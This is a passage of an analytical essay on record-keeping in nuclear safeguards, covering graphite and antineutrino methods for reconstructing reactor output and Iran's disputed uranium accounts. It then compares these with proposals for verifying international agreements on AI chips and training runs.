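*Nuclear archaeology* means estimating past production from physical traces in a reactor or its waste. It arose partly because states' records of military production may be incomplete or false. The physicist Steve Fetter proposed one of its best-tested methods in 1993, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) then developed that method in detail.

The method uses the graphite that slows down neutrons in reactors like the one at Yongbyon. Operators change the fuel, but the graphite normally stays in place for the reactor's whole life. It contains traces of boron and titanium, and neutrons gradually lower the ratios of boron-10 to boron-11 and titanium-48 to titanium-49. Analysts drill samples from a few hundred points, measure the ratios, and build a three-dimensional map of the neutrons the graphite has absorbed, which they use to calculate how much plutonium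 the reactor has made in total. In a test at a British reactor, the method was accurate to within 1 to 5 per cent.

An estimate of total plutonium production accurate to 5 per cent would have been good enough in 1994 to show whether North Korea had replaced the whole core in 1989. If it had, the reactor would have made about 36.5 kg of plutonium by the 1994 discharge, compared with about 28 kg if it had not. An error of 5 per cent on the larger total is 1.8 kg, about a fifth of the difference. Proving the removal of only a few hundred rods would have been much harder. The test also becomes less sensitive as the reactor keeps running, because the same percentage error amounts to more kilograms as the total grows. With the two later cores in Christensen and colleagues' figures, the total would be about 63 kg and the 5 per cent error 3.2 kg.

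The graphite shows lifetime production, but not when the reactor made the plutonium or how much of it a plant later separated. Drilling also damages the reactor's core and requires the state's cooperation. But unlike the fuel rods, the graphite was still in the reactor in 2013, and it is very hard to tamper with.

A less intrusive proposal is to measure antineutrinos, particles that fission products emit as they decay and that no practical shielding can stop. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) estimated that finding the waste from a full Yongbyon core would take an exposure of 1 to 2 tonne-years (a one-tonne detector running for one to two years) at 25 metres, and 50 to 200 tonne-years at 100 metres. Christensen and colleagues calculated that a five-tonne detector outside the reprocessing plant could have measured the plutonium from the first core to within 1.67 kg.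 But these figures left out background from cosmic rays, which Christensen and colleagues estimated would be hundreds to thousands of times stronger at ground level than the signal from the waste, and the detectors available in 2013 could not have made the measurements.

*Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) examines the waste in more detail than earlier work, using Bayesian inference to reconstruct a reactor's history from isotope ratios. An analyst starts with a range of possible histories and calculates the ratios each would leave. Histories whose calculated ratios closely match the measured ones become more probable, and the others less so. Several histories may fit about equally well, particularly if a tank contains waste from more than one campaign.

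Operating records could help to choose between the possible histories. The paper cites a 2017 chapter by Alexander Glaser and Malte Göttsche on stockpile declarations and "cooperative nuclear archaeology", in which a state helps outsiders to check its past production. If analysts trust a log's campaign dates, they can exclude every history that doesn't fit those dates and estimate the plutonium more precisely. If the log is in dispute, they should first estimate production without it, as the IAEA's analyst did in South Africa, and then compare the estimate with the log. At Yongbyon, if the graphite implied 36 kg by 1994 but the logs added up to 28 kg, the mismatch would show that the logs were wrong, even if they were internally consistent.

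## Iran: uranium experiments of the 1990s in a present-day material balance

In South Africa and North Korea, most of the disputed production took place before each country had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Iran's agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974, so it applied when staff at a laboratory in Tehran made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000 without telling the IAEA. Iran declared the work in 2003 and 2004. In 2022 the IAEA measured the remaining material at another plant and found less uranium than Iran had declared.

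The Jabr Ibn Hayan Multipurpose Laboratory (JHL) was undeclared until 2003. According to an IAEA report of June that year, it was storing natural uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 without reporting it: 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 kg of uranium dioxide. Iran acknowledged the shipment after the IAEA asked about it. The supplier state had confirmed it only recently, after repeated enquiries.

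### How the gap moved from one plant to another

In March 2022, Iran dissolved the leftover solid waste and pieces of uranium metal from the laboratory at its Uranium Conversion Facility (UCF) in Isfahan, while the IAEA verified the work. Iran declared that this material contained 302.7 kg of natural uranium, according to the IAEA Director General's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA's own figure was lower, but the report does not give it. The often-quoted 302.7 kg is therefore the amount Iran declared, and the amount missing is much smaller.

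Dissolving the waste probably made the error easier to find, because a sample from a well-stirred solution is much more representative than one from solid waste.

In February 2024 Iran sent corrected accounting reports, which stated that the waste had contained less uranium than it had declared in 2003–2004. The IAEA then considered the discrepancy at the conversion facility to be rectified. But the waste was also one of the outputs of the experiments, so lowering its uranium content opened a gap in the laboratory's balance. An example with invented figures shows how this works:

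| Uranium (kg) | As first declared | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the experiments | 400 | 400 |
| Metal produced | 250 | 250 |
| Waste, according to the state | 150 | 140 |
| **Unaccounted for at the laboratory** | **0** | **10** |
| Waste, as measured after dissolution | 140 | 140 |
| **Difference at the conversion facility** | **10** | **0** |

In both columns 10 kg is missing, and the correction changes only where and when it went missing. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2024) wrote in *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* that in the real case, too, the uranium might have disappeared from the laboratory before the waste went to Isfahan.

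In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that the balance for the experiments included material unaccounted for (MUF) that measurement errors could not explain. In August and September it told Iran that the amount was larger than it had previously said.

### Iran's explanations

| Step | Iran's declaration or explanation | IAEA's measurement or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolution, March 2022 | 302.7 kg of natural uranium | Less than 302.7 kg; exact figure not published |
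| First explanation, February 2024 | The waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003–2004 | Accepted for the conversion facility, but left uranium unaccounted for at the laboratory |
| Second explanation, October 2024 | The IAEA's evaluation of the laboratory is "not correct", and the conversion facility's reports "must be revised" | Rejected; the correction was technically sound and reopening it would not help |
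| Third explanation, June 2025 | The material was under IAEA seal from 2003, so there was no imbalance | Board of Governors noted nine days later that material was "still unaccounted for" |
| Latest status | Iran maintains that it has declared everything | Unresolved |

Iran can make either the laboratory's balance or the conversion facility's balance close by changing the waste figure, but not both. If Iran restored the higher figure, as in its second explanation, the laboratory's balance would improve. But the conversion facility would again have less uranium than its books showed, a gap that the first explanation had closed.

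Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA gives the third explanation in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which relies on the inspectors' seals on the uranium containers. A seal is good evidence that nobody removed uranium after 2003, but it does not show how much was in the containers when the inspectors sealed them. If the seals stayed intact, the shortfall must date from before 2003, when the laboratory was outside safeguards, and this supports the IAEA's case.

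A more innocent explanation is that staff estimated the uranium in the waste badly, or lost some in filters and equipment, as happened in South Africa. The IAEA has ruled out measurement error, but outsiders can't check this because the agency has not published how much uranium went into the experiments or how accurately it was measured. In its resolution of 12 June 2025, the Board noted that the agency could not determine whether Iran had consumed the material, mixed it with declared material, or kept it outside safeguards (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025; the February report has the same title).

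### Why a few kilograms of natural uranium mattered

The published figures suggest that the missing amount is on the order of kilograms. Albright and colleagues quoted an earlier IAEA reference to a "possible discrepancy of several kilogrammes" in the accounting records of the experiments. The IAEA Director General issued a comprehensive report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2025/25), on 31 May 2025. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the IAEA assessed in that report that the laboratory had produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal. This may overlap with the unaccounted-for material, but the two amounts need not be equal.

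Ten kilograms of natural uranium contains about 71 grams of uranium-235, or roughly a thousandth of a significant quantity. Even the full 302.7 kg contains only about 2.2 kg of uranium-235. An inspector who judged the discrepancy by size alone would have little reason to pursue it for years.

The IAEA pursued it because Iran may have used the metal to make *explosively driven neutron sources*, small devices that release neutrons to start the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. They need very little uranium, and it need not be enriched. The agency assesses that Iran drilled and processed natural uranium metal for these devices in 2003 at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran, and believes that the metal came from the 10 kg made at the laboratory. Iran rejects this and complained that the agency first raised the neutron sources in the May 2025 report, without discussing them with Iran beforehand.

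The significant quantity is therefore a poor guide to the importance of the missing metal, because it measures progress towards having enough material for a bomb, and the metal matters as evidence of work on a bomb's design.

### Why the dispute goes back so far

The experiments are still in dispute decades later for several reasons. Iran concealed them until 2003. The waste then stayed in storage for most of two decades, and its declared uranium content was not well tested until Iran dissolved the waste. The IAEA's wider investigation of Iran's past work also paused between 2015 and 2018, after the nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA).

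The five-year clause would have helped little. On the literal reading, an operator could have discarded records of the 1995 experiments in 2000, those of the last experiments in 2005, and the measurements behind Iran's 2003–2004 declaration by 2009, thirteen years before the dissolution. A rule like Euratom's would have required the laboratory to keep those measurements for at least five years after the waste left. They would be especially useful now because they would show whether anyone had measured the uranium in the waste or only guessed the amount.

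However, no retention rule would have guaranteed honest records of the experiments. People who hide an experiment from the IAEA have reason not to record it, or to destroy the records before inspectors arrive. The dispute depends more on the waste, which Iran kept and the IAEA could eventually measure, than on surviving records.

### Records requested, supplied and doubted

The corrected accounting reports of February 2024 are the most important documents Iran is known to have supplied on the material balance. The IAEA's public account of the dispute mentions no laboratory notebooks, weighing logs or sampling results from the 1990s, so it is unclear whether such records survive or the agency has seen any.

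The IAEA had also been looking for a particular metal disc, which it believed Iran had drilled at Lavisan-Shian. It gave Iran supporting documents, including photographs, and received no reply, according to the IAEA (2022). In September 2020 inspectors carried out extra checks at JHL, where Iran had made similar discs. There was little evidence to find at Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had demolished and levelled in 2003 and 2004. In January 2022 the IAEA stopped treating the disc as an outstanding issue, without having accepted Iran's account. It cited the lack of information from Iran, the levelling of the site, and the time that had passed.

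Information is also missing about shipping containers at Turquzabad, an open-air warehouse in Tehran where inspectors found uranium particles in 2019. In 2025 the IAEA assessed that Iran had used the warehouse to store material and equipment from JHL and from Varamin, a former pilot plant. The agency believes that some containers left the warehouse intact in 2018. In August 2023 Iran said that workers had dismantled all the containers on site. It promised information on where the pieces had gone, but had provided none by February 2025. It did show IAEA officials a film of a container being dismantled, to support its claim that the work could be done quickly.

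Iran says that the case about these sites depends on forged documents and photographs from Israel, and it attributes the uranium particles to sabotage. The claim of forgery carries some weight against conclusions based mainly on photographs from an adversary's intelligence service, but much less against the laboratory's material balance, which is based mainly on Iran's own declarations and the IAEA's measurements.

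### What each side thinks the agreement requires

The IAEA treats the duty to account for nuclear material as having no time limit. It put its questions to Iran under Article 69 of the safeguards agreement, which covers requests to clarify reports, and under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying provisionally. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, but the dispute over the material balance continued because the safeguards agreement still requires a correct and complete declaration. In June 2025 the Board demanded "all information, documentation and answers" that the agency needed on the particles and the missing material or equipment, and set no limit on their age.

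Iran says that it has declared all its nuclear material and activities and that the IAEA has verified them. Its main legal argument is that the Board settled the past issues in December 2015, when it adopted a resolution that noted the Director General's final assessment of them and closed its consideration of the item. Iran therefore regards the later questions as a politically motivated attempt to reopen the matter. It also says that it granted access to the disputed sites voluntarily, because the IAEA's reasons were not detailed enough to oblige it to do so under Article 69 or the protocol. In its reply of June 2025, Iran did not cite the five-year clause or claim that it had lawfully discarded any records.

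The closure argument has some force for weapons research, which the 2015 assessment covered, but it is weaker for nuclear material. As the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* explains, the investigation that began in 2018 concerns Iran's duty to account for its material and does not reopen the inquiry into military work. In 2015, the Board also could not have settled a measurement that the agency made in 2022.

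Iran has a better point when it quotes the IAEA's conclusion that the material Iran had declared remained in peaceful activities in 2024. That conclusion covers only declared material, so it is consistent with the agency's position on the laboratory. On 12 June 2025 the Board nevertheless found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. It also found, under Article 19, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.

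A separate dispute over when Iran must report new plants could affect record-keeping. In 2003 Iran accepted a change to its Subsidiary Arrangements, called modified Code 3.1, which requires it to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran stopped applying the change in 2021, calling it a voluntary measure tied to the nuclear deal. The IAEA replied that under Article 39 a state can alter these arrangements only by agreement with the agency. A longer retention period in a Facility Attachment would have the same legal basis, so if Iran's view prevailed, a state could presumably drop that period without the agency's agreement.

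### Losing track of material already verified

On 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's resolution, Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities. The United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for safety reasons. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the uranium conversion facility was among the places hit. If the dissolved uranium from JHL was still there, it may now be impossible to measure again.

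A more urgent problem was enriched uranium that inspectors had recently verified. Iran then had 440 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. If all of it were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

On the day the attacks began, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The Director General replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded facility (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors would later most need a record of what Iran had moved, when, and to where.

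On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency answered that Iran could not suspend implementation of its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances" (IAEA, 2025). It asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated design information on the damaged plants. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement in Cairo that set out a framework for inspections and reports, and inspectors visited some undamaged facilities. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding that Iran provide "precise information on nuclear material accountancy" without delay (IAEA, 2025). The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

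In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The practical objection is reasonable for inspections of a collapsed tunnel that might contain unexploded bombs, but less convincing for reports, since a state can write down what it knows about its material without excavating it. The IAEA offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, and the EU statement cited the agency's view that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. A second war began on 28 February, with further strikes on nuclear facilities.

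The Director General's report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes no improvement. Apart from information on the Bushehr power station, Iran had told the IAEA nothing about the status of its declared material and facilities. The agency could not confirm the state of the uranium stocks, determine whether enrichment was continuing, or rule out diversion of material. This does not establish that a diversion took place. The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let inspectors visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

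At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*). By then inspectors had been without access to the bombed sites for seventeen months, although they normally check highly enriched uranium about once a month.

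### Old records and missing new ones

| | Laboratory experiments, 1995–2000 | Bombed facilities since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Natural uranium, including about 10 kg of undeclared metal | Enriched uranium, including 440 kg at up to 60 per cent |
| Uranium-235 | About 0.07 kg in the metal | Up to about 264 kg in the 60 per cent material |
| IAEA's starting point | Declarations Iran made years later | Inventories that inspectors had verified |
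| Main gap | What went into the experiments and where the metal went | Where the material is now, and how much remains |
| Could a new inspection settle it? | Probably not, if Iran used up the metal | Mostly, if Iran can produce the material |

Inspectors may never be able to check the laboratory's old records, even if Iran hands over every page it has. For the enriched uranium, the agency has its own figures up to June 2025 but nothing since. Nobody outside Iran can tell whether plant staff are still keeping ledgers and withholding them, or have stopped. Iran could hand over existing ledgers later, but if nobody recorded the material's movements, a reconstruction would be much less reliable.

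Suppose Iran eventually shows inspectors 400 kg of the 60 per cent uranium and says that the bombing destroyed the other 40 kg. Those 40 kg would contain 24 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. A June 2025 log of each container and its room would let inspectors check the claim against the damage and their own earlier lists. Without one, they would have to search the rubble for traces of uranium or take Iran's word.

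The IAEA's own monitoring records have a gap that began in June 2022, when Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the nuclear deal. The agency lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, some centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and the IAEA (2025) does not expect to restore it. Even if Iran cooperates later, inspectors can count only the centrifuges it shows them, and they have no independent record of how many it made while the cameras were gone.

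A longer retention period would protect the records made before the attacks, although it does not help with records that nobody makes. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021, so on the literal reading of the five-year clause, its operators could have started discarding the earliest logs of that production in 2026, while inspectors were waiting to return. If the impasse lasts until mid-2030, on the same reading the operators could discard the last records made before the inspectors left.

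## Records in proposals for verifying AI compute

Safeguards inspectors try to work out how much nuclear material a state has and what became of it. Several researchers have proposed asking similar questions about AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Inspectors would need to know which chips exist, where they are, and what their owners used them for. They could then check compliance with, for example, a limit on the computation used to train any one model, or a duty to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely.

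The most detailed survey of the options is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer-reviewed. In its framework, inspectors check that declared computing happened as described and that the resulting models comply with the rules. They also check that the declarations cover everything done in known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Nuclear safeguards make the same distinction between correct and complete declarations.

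All these schemes are proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the fullest draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. In November 2025, the group wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

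### Accounts of chips

The detailed comparison with nuclear verification goes back to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker reviewed IAEA safeguards, US-Russian missile treaties, and nuclear test bans. He found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, though weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. In an appendix, he worked out how inspectors could verify accounts of chips, mostly with methods that states had already accepted for nuclear weapons or materials.

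Under this scheme, each state would tell an international organisation the locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of its most advanced AI chips. It would also declare the machines that make the chips. The chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in transit between them.

To check the account, inspectors would pick identifiers from the list at random and ask the operator to produce those chips, which could show that some had gone missing. They would also count the chips in the server rooms and read some of their identifiers, to find chips that were not on the list. This is simpler than accounting for plutonium powder, because each chip has a serial number and nobody has to estimate how much material is left in the pipes.

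An operator could still claim that a missing chip had left the day before. Baker therefore suggested that data centres hold each chip for a minimum time after receiving it, as some fuel plants do with new deliveries. The obligations he listed for states require regular updates to the accounts but, unlike his suggestion for chips, they set no retention period for old versions.

Records of chips are more reliable if they start at the factory. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of chip owners run by a group of governments. Fewer than two dozen plants could then make chips with small enough features. Monitors would follow each silicon wafer from the plant through cutting and packaging to the chips' first owner. If anything disappeared on the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Owners would update the directory when they sold or damaged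 a chip, and a large reported loss could lead to an investigation.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, common data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to move these chips into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections. They would then update the register at least every 90 days.

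A register updated every 90 days can miss a chip that leaves in the first week and returns in the tenth. The draft covers this gap by requiring states to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and get approval from a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, which may also demand chain-of-custody records. Broken chips count as working until the inspectorate has overseen their destruction, and the state must document the destruction with a certificate. Without that rule, an owner could hide chips by writing them off as scrap, much as a nuclear plant could hide plutonium by overstating its waste.

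### Records of what the chips computed

A complete list of chips shows what a state could have done with them, but inspectors need *usage records* to find out what it did. These records show what a chip or cluster computed, when, and for whom.

Shavit's scheme gets part of this record from the chips. Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and a large model's weights are spread over many chips. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip and copy the weights it held to storage that the developer controls. The software would also compute a *hash* of the copy, a short code that matches only that set of numbers and does not reveal them. The hash would stay in memory that only the built-in software can write to, or go to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing would be random because a developer who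 knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy was made.

One fragment of an unknown model doesn't tell an inspector much, so the developer must also keep a *training transcript*. This contains the settings of the training run, the training data in the order used, and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the full model at intervals during training. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would repeat only selected segments. They would start from one checkpoint, train for k steps on the recorded data, and test whether

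‖W<sub>i+k</sub> − W′<sub>i+k</sub>‖ < ε,

where W<sub>i+k</sub> is the next checkpoint in the transcript, W′<sub>i+k</sub> is the one the inspectors obtain, and ε is a small tolerance. They need the tolerance because tiny hardware variations make even two honest repetitions drift apart.

Inspectors would compare the developer's records with a record that the developer could not easily write or change. The developer could also log a hash of the settings and training data before training starts. It could not then invent a false history to fit a snapshot, because it would not know in advance when the chip would take one. Logging this hash in advance is harder for some kinds of reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during training.

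The snapshot hash resembles the accounting report in safeguards, and the transcript resembles the scale reading. The hash is small and could easily be kept for years. The transcript is very large, since each checkpoint may take terabytes, and it stays with the developer. If the developer deletes it, the hash can still show that the chip held some set of weights, but nobody can work out how those weights were trained.

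Inspectors would need to visit only some of the chips. Shavit assumed that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip in use for a month has about a 5 per cent chance of holding no snapshot. The table gives his estimates for an owner with 100,000 chips, if inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of detecting a prohibited run within 30 days of its end. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one step of arithmetic.

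| Size of the prohibited run | FLOP | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 |
| A projected larger model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they leave snapshots on more chips. He estimated that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 of 10 million chips a year to detect runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But he expected the number of inspections to rise as chips became faster and training methods more efficient, since fewer chips could then do the same work.

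Scher and colleagues rely less on the chips and more on people. Under their draft, a state must report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, with all the code and training data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and the developer provides checkpoints on request. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At every declared cluster, inspectors may require the operator to declare its workloads and may have some of them rerun to check the declarations.

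Another check, proposed in the 2025 survey, is to meter the electricity that servers use, estimate *chip-hours* from it (one chip-hour is one AI chip available or in use for one hour), and compare the total with the declared workloads. The meter can show that some work is missing from the declarations. Inspectors still need the workload records to find out what the rest of the electricity was used for, because the same reading may fit one amount of training or a different amount of *inference*, which is running a finished model.

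Other useful records already exist for unrelated reasons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data, bank reports of large purchases and electricity-grid data among ten possible verification methods. A state could evade them by making its own chips, buying through shell companies or putting a data centre inside a power station. Still, South Africa's electricity records helped inspectors because nobody had kept them for safeguards, and grid data could have the same advantage.

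### How inspectors would read secret files

Training data and model weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so none of these schemes gives inspectors a copy of the archive. In Shavit's scheme, the developer would at first report only hashes of its transcripts. It would later load the real files into a *trusted cluster*, a small set of chips that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The cluster would rerun the chosen segments, test the model against the rules, and report only whether it passed.

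The draft treaty allows inspectors supervised access to code and data, with a log of who looked at what, and forbids them to remove storage devices or data. Baker and colleagues borrow an IAEA practice for power meters, in which inspectors read the devices on site while the owner watches. The owner may also open a random sample of the meters to check for hidden functions.

Baker and colleagues also describe a way for employees to check a declaration. The company loads it onto an ordinary computer, and an engineer reads the parts about her own work. Representatives of both sides sit in the room but cannot see the screen, so the inspector doesn't learn the company's secrets and the company can't tell which entry made her pause. The inspector takes a hash of the file to confirm that it matches the declaration the company has made elsewhere. If the file says that 2,000 chips ran weather models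 in March and the engineer remembers training a language model on them, she can report the discrepancy. Like the former plant staff in South Africa, she could also explain unclear records, but only while she still remembers the work.

### Who keeps the records, and for how long

| Record | Holder | How inspectors see it | Stated retention period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounts (Baker) | States, which report them to an international organisation | Compare sampled identifiers with the chips present | None in the listed obligations |
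| Snapshot hashes (Shavit) | The chip or a trusted server | Read them during a chip inspection | No fixed period in the main design |
| Training transcripts (Shavit) | The developer | As hashes, then inside a trusted cluster | Until inspection |
| Power readings (Baker and colleagues) | Devices in the data centre | On site, with the owner present | None in the metering design |
| Chip registers and custody records (Scher and colleagues) | States and chip owners, with the register also sent to the inspectorate | Check documents and facilities | None in Article V |
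| Training code and data, checkpoints, workload declarations (Scher and colleagues) | Developers and data-centre operators | Supervised access and reruns | None in Articles IV and VII |

The only retention period in the table is from Shavit's scheme, in which the developer stores transcripts "until the Verifier inspects them". This makes sense if the aim is to catch a prohibited run within a month or a few months, but it works less well as a retention rule. Inspectors choose chips at random, so they may not reach any chip from a particular run for a long time, and the developer doesn't know when it may delete the transcript. Once a transcript passes inspection, the developer could delete it immediately. If researchers discovered a year later how to forge transcripts that pass this test, inspectors would want to examine the old files again, but the scheme would not have required anyone to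 keep them.

Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes, and compare this with the NPT, which left inspection procedures to agreements between each state and the IAEA. An annex could set the retention period. But a period negotiated later needs the state's consent, as with Facility Attachments, so the main text should set at least a minimum period and its starting date.

The proposals probably neglect retention because they focus on stopping a dangerous training run in time. Like the five-year clause in the model safeguards agreement, they are better suited to routine checks than to reconstructing past activity later. Shavit also lists transcript storage as a running cost, which gives developers a reason to want a short retention period.

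### What already works

Some of the necessary parts are ordinary products. Many chips already have *secure boot*, which lets a device start only with software that its maker has signed. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. Google has led the design of an open-source security component that outsiders can inspect for hidden functions. By 2023, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to build another such component, called Caliptra, into their chips. Electricity meters and cameras are common too, although measuring each chip's power use separately may require changes to the server.

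None of this amounts to a working system for usage records. The snapshot scheme needs built-in software that can find the weights in a chip's memory, even though different training programs store them in different places. It also needs a reliable way to detect forged transcripts. Computer scientists had already developed a related test, called *proof of learning*, to show who had trained a model, but others then found ways to fool it. An arms-control inspector would face a harder version of the problem, because the cheating developer knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the run.

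Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed the detection of forged code and data as an open problem, along with trusted clusters, suitable network taps and tamper-proof server enclosures. They thought states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. They expected that a determined state could get around all three until researchers made substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which need little new technology but depend on how many people know about a violation and whether they will talk.

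Scher and colleagues were similarly cautious about chips that could report on themselves. They cited a 2024 estimate that mechanisms good enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop, and as of November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. New chips would then have to reach data centres, or engineers would have to modify old ones.

Because the hardware is immature, the proposal begins with inspectors permanently on site. If the inspectorate cannot verify what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off. This is technically simple and gives owners a strong reason to help develop better methods. But it is a much heavier burden than IAEA safeguards impose on most plants, and a state that doubts the danger is unlikely to accept it.

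### Secrets and other kinds of computing

Chip owners may object that inspections will expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. Baker replied that nearly all states had disclosed where their nuclear energy plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union had even disclosed the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Data-centre locations are probably no more sensitive. To protect the data and software on the chips, he relies on methods that reveal only whether the owner followed the rules. The trusted cluster is the main candidate, but both sides must believe that its chips contain no hidden functions, and it must stay compatible with the hardware that developers use. Shavit acknowledged that this could prove quite difficult.

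Military and intelligence agencies have further reason to refuse. The draft treaty would let sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. But it acknowledges that treating sites differently could look unfair and weaken the agreement. A military data centre with lighter monitoring would also be an obvious place to do prohibited training.

Owners also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish this from training a neural network. He would exempt some chips at first and press owners to include more of them over time. The 2025 survey suggests moving such work to other kinds of processor, classifying the program by its code or its pattern of data movement, or developing a separate test for each type of work. If the work is not sensitive, inspectors could look at it directly. Until these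 measures work reliably, the usage records would not cover the exempted chips.

### Chips that nobody declared

Even complete records from every declared data centre would not cover a hidden one. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lacked the security features that the snapshot scheme needs, and governments did not know where some of them were. Shavit argued that these chips would matter less as newer ones became more powerful, and that the most advanced models would probably still need large numbers of chips that governments could monitor. That argument is weaker if training methods improve quickly, because a dangerous model might then need fewer chips.

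Governments could find large clusters of hidden chips more easily than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres equivalent to 10,000 H100s or more. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Their draft allows clusters of up to 16 because, on fairly optimistic assumptions, such a cluster would take about two years to reach the banned level of training. It relies on sales records, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find larger ones. Baker would also monitor chip factories and their suppliers to make it harder for a state to produce undeclared chips.

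Safeguards had the same limit in Iraq. Good records at known sites still help indirectly, because a cheating state then has to obtain chips, electricity and staff without leaving traces in anyone else's records.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Baker listed several similarities between verifying nuclear arms control and verifying AI treaties. Both involve equipment with peaceful and military uses, sensitive information, and private companies as well as governments. In both, verified accounts can help inspectors find violations. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than ones that states had managed in nuclear arms control.

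He also listed differences, some of which affect records directly. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth swab, and he knew of no equivalent for AI. AI inspectors might also have to judge whether a violation has taken place from limited access to software and computer hardware, which nuclear inspectors do not have to do. In the nuclear disputes, a missing logbook was sometimes less serious because the waste or the reactor's graphite preserved part of the history. Inspectors can measure a chip's electricity use and heat while it is running, but there is no known way to sample the chip years later and calculate what it did. They would therefore have to rely much more on records made at the time.

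The chip supply chain favours inspectors, because far fewer places make advanced chips than produce or process uranium. He roughly calculated that inspections would cost less than nuclear safeguards, or about the same, if the rules covered only large-scale training in data centres. He was unsure how many inspections AI would require in practice, and how much sensitive information inspectors would need to see.

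Political will is a more basic problem. States negotiated nuclear verification after seeing what the weapons could do, while some of the feared harms from AI were still speculative in 2023. Baker thought states would therefore accept less cost and intrusion for AI, though this might change as the risks became more pressing. His comparison shows that governments have accepted burdens of this size before, but not that they would do so for AI or that the hardware will be ready if they decide to.

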